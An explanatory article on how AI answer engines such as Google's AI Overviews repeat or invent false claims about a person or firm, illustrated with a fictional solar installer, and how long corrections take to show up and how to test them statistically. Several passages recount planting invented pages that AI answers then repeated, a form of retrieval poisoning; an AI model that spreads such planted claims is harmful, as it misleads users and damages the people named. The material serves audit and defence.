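# How quickly AI answer engines can correct a false claim about a person or company

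## What is an answer engine, and where can a false claim about someone come from?

An answer engine responds to a question with a single piece of generated prose, usually with links beside it. It usually searches the web first. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results. Others include ChatGPT with search and Perplexity. Older search engines instead return a ranked list of pages and leave the reader to decide which to open and which to trust.

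In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found AI Overviews in 7 countries the first year and 229 the next. They also cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, against 15% when none did. Fewer readers now reach a page that might correct a false claim in the summary.

Google warns on its help page for AI Overviews that they "can and will make mistakes". How quickly an answer engine can correct a false claim about a person or company depends first on where the claim came from, because a bad web page, a muddled summary, a trained model and a stored answer each need a different fix.

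### From question to answer

Suppose a homeowner has just had a quote from Tarn Hill Solar, a fictional installer of rooftop panels with a dozen employees. The homeowner asks an answer engine, "is Tarn Hill Solar in trouble?" and reads that the state attorney general is suing the company over misleading sales practices. No such lawsuit exists. False statements like this have led to real court cases.

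Google described how it produces its AI Overviews in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document new in November 2026. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main steps. Other answer engines follow the same general steps but differ in the details.

The answer engine first looks up the homeowner's question in the retrieval index, a stored copy of web pages. Google's systems check that the top-ranked results are relevant and pass snippets from them to the language model. The model may also run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's guide for website owners, a question about a weedy lawn produces extra searches on herbicides and on removing weeds without chemicals. A question about a solar firm "in trouble" might well produce a search for solar firms and lawsuits, which could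 bring in pages about other companies. Some material comes from outside the web pages. According to the same guide, the details in shopkeepers' Google business profiles can help them appear in answers.

The model then writes the answer, using both the snippets and its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. A generative model predicts a likely sequence of words from its training data, according to a Google post reported in MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026). It doesn't look facts up, so the retrieved text guides the answer without fully controlling it. Google says the model adds links to supporting pages only after writing the answer.

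Filters then determine whether the text appears. Search Engine Land listed the changes Google said it had made after a run of embarrassing overviews in 2024: better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and of user posts that could mislead, and fewer overviews on questions where they had proved unhelpful. These filters sort questions and sources by type, so a plausible, soberly worded sentence about a lawsuit would pass through all of them. Finally, the company may cache the finished answer and show it to the next person who asks.

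### Four origins of one false sentence

Suppose a local blogger confuses two court notices and posts that the state has sued Tarn Hill Solar. The engine retrieves the post and repeats the claim. This is a source error, meaning a false answer that repeats a false statement from a page the engine retrieved. The best-known real case is the 2024 Google overview that recommended eating rocks. The advice began as a joke in the satirical paper *The Onion*, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. According to 9to5Google, Google defended the overview by saying it had faithfully linked to one of the only sites that addressed the question.

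Now suppose that every page is true. A newspaper reports that the attorney general has sued Tarn Hill Home Finance, an unrelated and also imaginary lender that makes loans for solar panels. A trade directory describes Tarn Hill Solar. The model receives snippets from both and writes a sentence that wrongly connects the installer to the lawsuit against the lender. This is a synthesis error, a false answer that no source states, and it often comes from mixing up two people or companies. Google conceded in the same 2024 statement that its overviews sometimes "misinterpret language on webpages".

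The sentence could also come from the model's weights, even if no retrieved page mentions a lawsuit. In this version, the training data held many reports of states suing solar sellers, and perhaps a false post about Tarn Hill that its author deleted long ago. The model is therefore likely to finish a sentence about a solar firm in trouble by mentioning a lawsuit.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an overview comes from the model's weights. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, and these scored about as well as those with citations. The model may rely more on its weights than on the pages, the engine may write first and then look for pages that agree, or the pages themselves may have been out of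 date or departed from medical consensus. The researchers could not tell which.

The engine may also be showing an answer it wrote last month, before the blogger corrected the post. This looks uncommon for popular questions on Google. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared overviews for the same trending query on different days, and only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text. Google may still reuse answers for a few hours, or for longer on rarely asked questions, which the sample barely covered. A newly written answer can also repeat the false claim, which is one reason a single answer without it is weak evidence of a correction.

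A false claim is a source error if it appeared in what the engine read for that answer, and a synthesis error if it did not. A false claim from the model's weights is therefore a synthesis error, even if it originally came from a page that no longer exists. A cached answer keeps the type of error it had when the engine wrote it.

Correcting a web page fixes only the source error. Once the blogger corrects the post and the index takes in the new version, new answers can no longer copy the false claim from it. This doesn't work for the mix-up, because the newspaper's report about the lender is accurate and the newspaper would be right to refuse a correction. Google advises site owners to check their pages for factual errors and keep them up to date, which is sensible but doesn't help a firm whose pages are already accurate. Tarn Hill could publish a notice that it has no connection with the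 lender. That might help, but the notice would have to compete with other pages for retrieval, and the pages that the model confused would still be there.

It is hard to find out which kind of error has occurred. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query, so a firm that looks through the ordinary results may never see the page responsible. The links beside the answer are more useful for finding it, but if the engine attached them after writing the answer, they may point to a page that did not contribute to the error.

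### Why little-known firms and common names are most exposed

According to The Decoder, Google said in 2024 that the odd and wrong overviews that were real, rather than faked screenshots, arose mostly on searches that people seldom make. This is plausible because less is written about obscure subjects. The index holds thousands of pages about a large carmaker, but for Tarn Hill it may hold only a home page, a directory entry and a few customer reviews, so one false post about Tarn Hill would make up a much larger share of what the model receives.

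When the training data mentions a firm only a few times, the model's prediction also relies on what is typical of similar firms. A common name is another risk, because retrieval finds pages that match the words of a query, and those pages may describe someone else. A teacher who shares a name with a convicted fraudster has the same problem as Tarn Hill. This point about names is based on how retrieval works, and counts of such mix-ups would be better evidence.

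It is uncertain whether the engine will consult a small firm's own website. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked to little-visited sites significantly less often than traditional search did. Xu and colleagues found that overviews spread their links more widely than the first page of results, with the five most-cited sites taking 20.0% of links in overviews and 47.0% on the first page. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how much traffic a site gets and the second concerns how concentrated the links are among a few sites. Neither group looked at small businesses in particular.

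### How often is there a page to correct?

The study by Xu and colleagues comes closest to an answer. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the queries trending in the United States across 19 topics and typed each one into Google from a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches (13.7%). It showed one for 64.7% of questions and for 55.5% of queries beginning with "is", like the homeowner's.

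They then downloaded the text of the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to break each overview into single factual claims and compare every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. Two human annotators checked both steps. In a sample of 100 overviews, under 2% of the extracted claims were faulty, although the model missed about one fact in six. On 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, the model agreed with the annotators' final decision 98 times, and its two incorrect verdicts were too favorable to the overview.

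The table gives the result for 98,020 claims. The last column, which is inferred from the labels' definitions, shows what a wronged person could do if a claim with that label were false.

| Label | Share of claims | What the cited pages contain | Is there a cited page to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | The claim itself | Yes |
| Vague | 4.4% | Something broader or less precise | Perhaps |
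| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Conflicting statements | Yes, the page that is wrong |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The opposite of the claim | No, the page is already right |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Nothing on the point | No |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that were inconsistent with the cited pages. Omission was about 2.6 times as common as contradiction. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through the seller AXS, which no cited page mentioned. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flyby.

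The researchers told the checker to mark a claim as incorrect when the overview had swapped facts between two named things. The Tarn Hill sentence would more probably count as omitted, because firms do not usually publish statements that nobody is suing them, so there would be no page for it to contradict.

The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, and some claims that looked unsupported may have come from there. If every omitted or incorrect claim in an overview that cited such a platform was supported by it, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Live information was also a problem, because weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them, and the checker then marked down overviews that had been accurate when Google produced them.

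None of these percentages measures how often claims are false, since a claim can match a false source and a claim with no source can be true. The *New York Times* and the startup Oumi tested accuracy separately. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that overviews answered 91% of a standard set of factual questions correctly in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google objected that the answer key contained errors, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

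The fidelity figures still allow a rough comparison between errors that answer engines introduce and errors they repeat from their sources. Out of every 1,000 claims, about 27 contradicted the pages cited for them. If those pages were right, the 27 claims were false and there was no page to correct. About 890 claims were supported by their cited pages, and around 3% of those would have to repeat a false page for source errors to be as common. With the most generous allowance for the missing platforms, the 27 falls to about 12 and the 3% to a little over 1%. Some of the 70 omitted claims are surely false too, and would add to the errors with no page behind them. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages were true, so the real proportion is unknown, but errors of this kind are clearly too common to dismiss.

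On harder questions, the cited pages account for even less of the text. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements in their health overviews, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). Factual statements with no link to a source made up 20.8% of everything the overviews stated. They attribute the gap between their result and the 11% partly to longer, more complex questions and partly to a different checking model.

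Neither sample resembles a homeowner's search for a local installer. Trending queries concern sport, film and public events, which many pages cover. For a firm with only four or five pages about it, the share of false claims that no page states could be well above what the trending queries suggest. It could also be lower, if a single bad post supplies most of what the engine retrieves. Google has also moved Search to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, since both studies collected their data, as Schwartz notes.

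## When does a false claim count as corrected?

Suppose Tarn Hill Solar's owner hears about the invented lawsuit when a customer cancels an order, and reports it on 22 March to the operator, the company that runs the answer engine. The correction delay starts that day and has four parts. The operator's staff first spend seven days reading the complaint, deciding whether the statement is false and finding someone who can act on it. Making the fix takes another four days. The fix then takes a week to reach every stored copy and every product that could repeat the claim. Finally, somebody spends a week checking that the claim has stopped appearing. The delay ends on 16 April, after 25 days.

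The delay includes checking because nobody knows whether the earlier steps worked until someone checks. An operator that announces a fix on 2 April has finished only the first two steps, and some readers could still see the claim about the lawsuit for another week.

Total exposure starts earlier, when the claim first appears. If the engine first mentioned the lawsuit on 1 March, readers had already seen it for three weeks when the owner complained, and no complaint procedure could have shortened that period. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026) describes how the marketing agency discovered by chance that most of the AI models it asked associated it with high turnover among account managers, which it traced to a single client review from 2018. The agency had no system for monitoring such answers, so the claim may have circulated for a long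 time before the agency noticed it.

### Why one clean answer proves little

On 3 April the owner types in the homeowner's question and gets an answer that doesn't mention a lawsuit. This is weak evidence of a correction, because Google's overviews often change without anyone correcting them.

The largest study of how AI Overviews change comes from Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. Linehan's *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* reports that Ahrefs took more than 43,000 search terms, each with at least 16 overviews recorded over a month, and compared each overview with the next one for the same term. The content changed 70% of the time and lasted 2.15 days on average. Only 54% of the people, companies and places named in one overview appeared in the next. But the meaning hardly changed, with an average similarity score of 0.95,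 where 1.0 is a perfect match.

The text's true lifetime is probably shorter than 2.15 days, because Ahrefs did not check daily. Linehan shows two overviews about renters insurance, captured two minutes apart, with different emphases. The data came from Ahrefs' own tracking product, which the article promotes, but Xu and colleagues also found that overviews almost never repeat word for word. The similarity score calls for more caution because it describes the whole answer. A sentence about a lawsuit could disappear from a long answer about Tarn Hill, or reappear, and barely change the score.

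Part of the variation in answers is chance. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. On average, 66% of the pages cited in either AI overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for the ordinary search results. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit's answer engine 10,000 questions three times each and traced most of the variation between runs to retrieval. If a single blog post is the source of the lawsuit claim, the claim will tend to appear only when the engine retrieves that post.

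Wording has a larger effect. When Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits, such as "what's" for "what is", a similarity score that gives more weight to the top-ranked sources fell from 0.69 to 0.49. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the brands that AI assistants recommended. The lists overlapped by 50–61% when the researchers repeated a request exactly, and by 14–29% when they phrased it in two natural ways. Answers about one named firm probably vary less, because a request for recommendations lets the engine choose among many names.

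Products also differ, even within one company, so the absence of a false claim in one product's answers is little evidence that the others have dropped it. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini shared only 11% of their sources for the same query. In Seer Interactive's test, 5.7% of AI Overviews contained an error about the agency, compared with 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers.

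Location and account seem to matter less, at least within the United States. Moving the search between Newark and Austin lowered the overlap in sources only from 66% to 64%, while switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered it to 55%. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), annotators compared overviews on baby care and pregnancy from five American cities and found no significant difference in content. Grossman and colleagues also compared a signed-in browser with automated searches and found that their sources overlapped about as much as those from two automated runs. But they tested only one signed-in profile, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could behave differently.

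### How many clean answers are enough?

If a share p of answers contain the false claim and the answers are independent, the chance that n in a row omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such answers, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Once n reaches a few dozen, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

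| Clean answers, with no false ones | Highest rate not ruled out | Showings in 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Even if none of 60 answers repeats the false claim, the engine could still be repeating it 5% of the time. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 people who see an answer would read that the state is suing Tarn Hill. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,000 answers without the claim.

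The 5% is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the claim still appears. It also ignores what the tester already knows, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using all of that information. The most useful information here is how often the claim appeared before the fix. If it was in 12 of 60 answers then and in none of 60 now, something has changed, because at the old rate, 60 answers in a row without the claim would happen less than once in half a million tries. If it was in only 1 of 60 before, the same result would happen more than a third of the time without any fix.

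The owner should therefore run the test before the operator acts, and keep the answers. If the questions never produced the lawsuit claim in March, they cannot show in April that the claim has gone. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests, where a clean result is not evidence if the test would have come out clean anyway.

These calculations also assume that answers are independent, but real answers are not. A phrasing that retrieves the bad blog post once will probably retrieve it again, while another phrasing may never retrieve it. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured this effect by asking four models 120 questions such as "who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", five times each. For estimating how often the models named an individual professional, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

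The standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Żatuchin found ρ = 0.258. At that value, 3,000 answers from 100 phrasings asked 30 times each are equivalent to about 350 independent answers, which rules out only rates above roughly 0.9%. With 1,000 phrasings asked three times each, they are equivalent to nearly 2,000, and the bound drops to about 0.15%. Answers to a single phrasing, however often it is repeated, are never equivalent to more than about four independent answers.

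Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation. The value of ρ for one false claim about one firm could also be quite different. It can be estimated from the test before the fix, but not from a clean run, where every answer is the same.

### A test that a complainant or auditor could run

The tester first writes the false claim as one sentence: "The state attorney general is suing Tarn Hill Solar over its sales practices." The tester then writes a fixed set of questions that real customers might ask, say 100 of them. Seer Interactive used direct, indirect and comparative questions, which also suit this test. For Tarn Hill, these could be "Is the attorney general suing Tarn Hill Solar?", "Is Tarn Hill Solar trustworthy?" and "How does Tarn Hill compare with other local installers?" Direct questions alone are not enough, because an engine might deny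 the lawsuit when asked about it but still mention it to someone who asks about the firm's reputation.

The tester then asks every question three times on each of ten dates, in each product, which gives 3,000 answers per product. Testing on several dates matters because one day's answers can be unrepresentative. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same 200 questions about bird feeders to Gemini on nine days. National Geographic's website received about 3% of the citations on the first day and almost none after that. A false claim from one page could come and go in the same way, and a stored answer could keep appearing for a time after the fix. Sielinski also advises choosing the sample size in advance. An owner or operator who stops at the first reassuring run will tend to declare success too early.

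Few small firms could collect thousands of answers by hand. Automated collection seems a fair substitute for collecting Google's overviews manually, because the automated and signed-in searches matched closely, but the tester has to confirm that the automated version searches the web as the public one does. Żatuchin had to discard and repeat 600 answers from an OpenAI model because the first connection did not support web search and gave no warning.

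Scoring should be based on meaning, because a search for the word "lawsuit" would miss "Tarn Hill faces legal action from the state" and would wrongly flag "there is no lawsuit against Tarn Hill." It is safer to split each answer into single statements that make sense on their own, as Xu and colleagues did, so that "it is being sued" becomes a statement that names the company. Name matching can also fail. Żatuchin's first matching program could not recognize names that began with an accented capital letter, and it scored a car salesperson zero even though the models had named that person in 19 answers.

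A language model can do most of the scoring, but asking it repeatedly is a poor check on its judgment. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model gave less information than two independent ratings would have on the main benchmark. People should read a sample of the answers, including some that the model marked as free of the false claim. If the model misses one in six answers that repeat the claim, then the upper bound on how often the engine repeats it, based on 60 answers marked clean, rises from 5% to 6%.

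Refusals should be counted separately. Seer Interactive found that the six products it tested gave no answer to 31% of questions about the agency, and to 80% of the comparative ones. A refusal keeps the false claim from the reader, but it doesn't show that the engine would omit the claim if it answered. The report should therefore give, for each product, the number of questions, answers, refusals and appearances of the claim.

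### The same claim or a new one?

Suppose the April test is clean, but an answer in June includes the claim that Tarn Hill "settled with the state over misleading sales." The wording is new, but it still implies that the state took action against the firm over its sales practices. This is recurrence, the return of a false claim that seemed to be fixed. A claim that Tarn Hill has filed for bankruptcy would be a new false claim.

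When a false claim recurs, it makes sense to keep counting from the original complaint, because the operator already knows the claim is false. The bankruptcy claim is a different claim, so its correction delay starts when someone reports it. Without this distinction, an operator that had permanently removed the lawsuit claim would appear to have failed, and one that let the same claim return every month could call each return a new mistake.

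Some cases fall in between. If the June answer said that a county prosecutor was investigating the firm's sales practices, the accusation would be similar but the official and the action would differ. Before looking at the answers, the tester should decide which details are essential to the claim. For Tarn Hill, these are probably that a public authority has taken action and that the reason is dishonest selling. If so, the county version counts as a recurrence.

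A false claim that seems to have returned may have been there all along. If a false claim about a lawsuit still appears in 1% of answers, a test of 60 independent answers has about a 55% chance of missing it. If a test in April missed the claim and an answer in June repeated it, the claim would seem to have returned even though the engine had not changed.

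## How fast does a corrected web page change the answer?

The owner of Tarn Hill Solar finds the blog post behind the lawsuit claim and writes to the blogger, who corrects it the same afternoon. At first, answer engines' answers about the firm don't change. A crawler, the program that downloads pages for a search engine, has to visit the post again, and the new text has to replace the old text in the retrieval index. The engine then has to select the corrected post for the homeowner's question and avoid other pages with the same mistake. Finally, the model has to write its answer from the text it received. The first two steps can take from less than a day to several weeks. The last two have no fixed length, and the correction can fail at either one.

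### Getting the new text into the index

Crawlers cannot directly detect that a page has changed. Bing's crawler prioritizes relevant pages that are missing from its index and pages that have probably changed, according to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*. Madhavan, in *IndexNow*, a set of slides about Bing's crawling, calls the process mostly "smart" guessing. It works worst for small, quiet sites, because they often send no signal when they change and the crawler has visited them too seldom to learn a pattern. A correction on a hobby blog may therefore wait longer to be crawled than one on a newspaper's site.

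Google tells site owners that crawling takes from a few days to a few weeks, even after they request it. Google limits the number of requests, and repeating one doesn't speed up the crawl. Only the person who manages a site can request a crawl, so Tarn Hill depends on the blogger for this as well.

The marketing agency Express Writers saw a similar range on its own website. Its *How Fast Do LLMs Learn New Facts?* reports that, as of 13 July 2026, Google had last crawled the home page that same day, another page eight days earlier, and a third page, published at the end of May, about 27 days earlier. The newest page first appeared in Google's results 16 days after publication.

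Tarn Hill's owner can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* without the blogger's help. Anyone with a Google account can use it to report a page that has disappeared or changed significantly. The owner enters the post's address and a word or two from the old search snippet that no longer appear on the page. Processing can take a few days. Google drops the page from its results if it is gone. If the page has only changed, Google removes the old snippet, and the new text appears after the crawler's next visit.

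The owner must file a separate request for every address where the post appears. Google refuses the request if the text is still on the live page, and Google's *Denials for refresh outdated content or SafeSearch label requests* advises asking the site's webmaster to remove it. The instructions cover search results and don't mention AI Overviews. Because overviews start from snippets of the top-ranked results, removing an old snippet may also keep it out of new overviews, but Google doesn't promise this.

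The blogger can notify Bing of the change through a protocol called IndexNow. The website sends a list of changed addresses, and the service passes it on to the participating search engines, which Madhavan lists as Bing, Yandex, Naver, Seznam, Yep and Amazon. Google does not take part, according to Website Spec's *IndexNow*. The message arrives immediately, but each engine still decides whether and when to crawl the page.

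Bing says IndexNow helps AI systems use the current version of a page. Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search* recommends combining IndexNow with a sitemap that lists a site's pages and gives accurate modification dates.

OpenAI has not published how long ChatGPT's search takes to reflect an edited page. Its only published figure is that search takes about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for search (OAI-SearchBot) and training data (GPTBot), and a site can allow one and block the other.

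A third program, ChatGPT-User, may open a page when someone asks a question, in which case the corrected text could reach an answer within minutes. But OpenAI warns advertisers that services that protect websites from hostile bots sometimes block its crawlers by mistake, so the blogger should first check whether the site is blocking them.

Perplexity gives no times on its help page about crawling, but says it may still index the domain, headline and a brief factual summary when a site blocks its crawler. A blogger who blocked crawlers instead of correcting the post could therefore leave the headline "State sues Tarn Hill Solar" in the index without the article's text.

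Engines split pages into chunks when they index them, and Bing's *Evolving role of the index* warns that this can distort a page's meaning. If the blogger leaves the false sentence in the first paragraph and adds a correction at the foot of the post, the two could end up in different chunks, so it's safer to rewrite the sentence itself.

### How quickly engines pick up something new

Marketing firms have run most of the speed tests. These tests usually measure how fast engines pick up new information, which is easier than removing an old claim.

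The skier Lindsey Vonn ruptured a knee ligament in a crash on 30 January 2026, a week before the Winter Olympics. For *How Fast Does AI Learn?* (2026), the agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI products the same 11 questions between 25 January and 6 February. It scored 361 answers from 0 (no information about the crash) to 3 (a full and accurate account). All 78 answers from before the crash scored 0.

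On the day of the crash, Perplexity averaged 2.0 and AI Overviews 1.5. By the next day, both products, along with Gemini and AI Mode (Google's conversational search), averaged 2.6 to 2.9. Seer Interactive counts ChatGPT as a fifth product that caught up within 24 hours. Claude and Meta AI stayed close to 0 for the whole week.

The data includes only 19 ChatGPT answers, and all those from after the crash came from a single day, 31 January. Claude's score may also reflect the test more than the product. In a separate study of answers about its own brand, Seer Interactive noticed that Claude, run through the same collection tool, commonly answered from its training data without citing outside pages. A person using Claude with web search might have had a different result.

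The crash was also international news, with many fresh reports for engines to find. The blogger's correction is one edited page.

One page can be enough to change an answer when nobody else has written about the subject. In January 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray published an AI-generated post about a Google ranking update that never happened. Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop* that AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours, including an invented detail about leftover pizza. ChatGPT soon repeated it with a note that it didn't match Google's official communications.

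Ray wondered whether her site's good reputation had helped. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a similar test on a personal site with little traffic. He published an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill and put himself first. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat it, according to the BBC report that Ray quotes.

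Crawling, indexing, selection and writing can therefore together take less than a day. Both tests used questions that only the invented page could answer. Google told the BBC that such "data voids" can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop overviews from appearing for them. Questions about a small firm like Tarn Hill can also have few other pages that answer them, so a false post about it could spread just as fast.

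Answer engines may take longer to select a correction. Profound, a company that tracks citations in AI answers, studied about 900 new marketing pages and reported that ChatGPT or Claude cited 90% of them within 37 days. The newsletter Ephemeral points out that the sample includes only pages that one of the two eventually cited, so the study doesn't show how many new pages neither cited.

### Why an old claim is harder to remove

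A single page can bring a false claim to the model, so removing the claim means correcting or taking down every page that repeats it. Suppose the engine retrieves the blogger's post for 40% of questions about Tarn Hill, and each of four copies on other sites for 10%. If these retrievals are independent, the chance that at least one of the five pages reaches the model is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or 61%. After the blogger corrects the original, the chance that at least one of the uncorrected copies reaches the model is still 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Each copy also has to be corrected by its own site's editor and then crawled again.

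Ray's story spread this way. She deleted the post after people told her they had seen the fake update in news feeds and on sites that copy other sites' text. She doesn't say whether the AI answers stopped repeating it.

Another fake update, which Ray did not invent, stayed in AI answers much longer. In 2025, she asked Perplexity for industry news, and it described a September "Perspective" update to Google's rankings that had never happened. Its two citations were agency blog posts that she judged to be AI-generated. Perplexity's chief executive saw her complaint on social media and alerted the company's head of search. Months later, ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews were still describing the update as real.

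Ray theorizes that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites rewrite it, and engines then treat the repetition as agreement. LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update*, an agency guide revised on 19 March 2026, still described the update as real. It's unclear whether a person or a model wrote the guide, but an engine could cite it either way.

Ray has since become the subject of a similar error. In *I watched an SEO fake a Google update*, Bernstein (2026) says she invented the September update and planted it in AI-generated posts. Ray says she discovered the September update and invented only the January one. An engine that retrieves Bernstein's article could now repeat this false claim about her, and she can't fix it by editing her own page.

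An old page can also shape answers years later, as the 2018 client review did for Seer Interactive. The agency's *GEO Experiment* reports that its author ignored the review, assuming readers would discount one complaint in the agency's 24-year history.

Engines cite many recently updated pages. *Content Recency's Impact on AI Visibility in 2026* (2026), a study by the agency Seer Interactive, covers 7,683 pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had cited repeatedly in four industries. Of these, 75% had been updated within the past year. The study has no comparison group of uncited pages, so it can't show that updating a page earns citations. Pages cited in all four months of the study were less likely to have been updated in the past year (68%) than pages cited in only one month (86%).

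The wording of a question can also bring back old material. In the Olympics test, the agency also asked about a recovery routine after knee surgery. Perplexity and AI Overviews both scored 0 on that question, and their answers discussed Vonn's earlier knee surgery instead of the new injury. A question about Tarn Hill's reputation could get an answer based on older pages than a direct question about the lawsuit would.

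The hot-dog story is a limited example of a claim being removed. After Germain's report, ChatGPT answered the same question with a list of hypothetical champions, according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's title but described it as fake. It's unclear whether OpenAI intervened or ChatGPT found news coverage of the hoax. Few small firms could expect a correction to get that much coverage.

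Google's updated spam policy explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. The policy may help against planted pages, but it probably wouldn't apply to the blogger who wrote about Tarn Hill, who made an honest mistake.

The strongest evidence on corrections comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization. In February 2026, it began questioning ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing its fact checks and again afterward. In the first five months, it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after.

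Five of the six later errors were repeats. In the sixth, Grok had attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

About 15% of the errors on Full Fact's list remained after publication, assuming Full Fact asked every question again, which it doesn't confirm. One correct answer is also weak evidence that an error has gone. The products responded differently to the same correction. Grok and one Gemini model drew on Full Fact's article and stopped describing a fake image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, while two other Gemini models continued to call it real.

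Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested it later. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience. Even so, a fact check is probably a best case for a correction, because an established publisher devotes a whole page to one claim, and Full Fact's questions addressed that claim directly.

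### When the model's weights disagree with the page

If the model learned the lawsuit claim in training, the claim stays in the weights even when the engine retrieves the corrected post. In the small tests available, answers usually followed the retrieved page rather than what the model had learned in training.

The clearest example is Express Writers' test of what AI assistants said about its ownership. Before it published a page with the current facts, all five assistants it checked gave outdated information. Six weeks later, all three answers from assistants with web access were correct, but all five from models with browsing disabled were still out of date.

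Three correct answers are a small sample. Even if they were independent, the old facts could still appear up to 63% of the time, by the rule used earlier for clean answers. The answers also cited Crunchbase and LinkedIn, so the agency's own page may not have determined what they said. None of them repeated the distinctive sentence that the agency had put on the page as a marker.

In other tests, the old information may have come from the models' weights. Meta AI's answers stated that Vonn had retired in 2019, with no mention of her comeback. Grok's error about Mamdani could also have come from training data that ended before he took office in January 2026. Tests of public products rarely show which text the model received, so it's hard to tell whether it ignored a correct page or never saw one.

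The weights can also affect which pages an engine retrieves. Ray watched GPT-5.4, then available only to paying ChatGPT users, research a real Google update in March 2026. The model added the names of respected experts to its searches and limited some searches to their pages. That should help with well-known subjects, but a model is unlikely to have learned which sources are reliable on a local solar installer.

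### When there is no page to correct

Correcting pages can't directly remove a synthesis error, such as the mix-up between Tarn Hill Solar and Tarn Hill Home Finance. The usual advice is to publish a clear denial instead.

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, tested a version of this advice for Ahrefs by creating a website for an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights and asking eight AI products 56 questions. Many of the questions assumed something false, such as a celebrity endorsement.

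Makosiewicz then added an official question-and-answer page with explicit denials, planted three false stories about the firm on other sites, and asked the questions again.

| Product | Before the denials and false stories | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two versions | Right on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the official page in 84% of answers and repeated planted claims in under 7% |
| Gemini | Often treated the firm as nonexistent | Repeated planted claims in about 37–39% of answers |
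| Perplexity | Wrong on about 40% of questions | Repeated planted claims in about 37–39% of answers |
| Copilot | Handled neutral questions but not leading ones | Blended all three false stories |
| Claude | Said that the firm did not exist | Still said that the firm did not exist |

AI Mode and Grok also repeated the false stories. The most persuasive story was a supposed investigation, published on the blogging site Medium, that debunked some obviously made-up claims and then added new ones.

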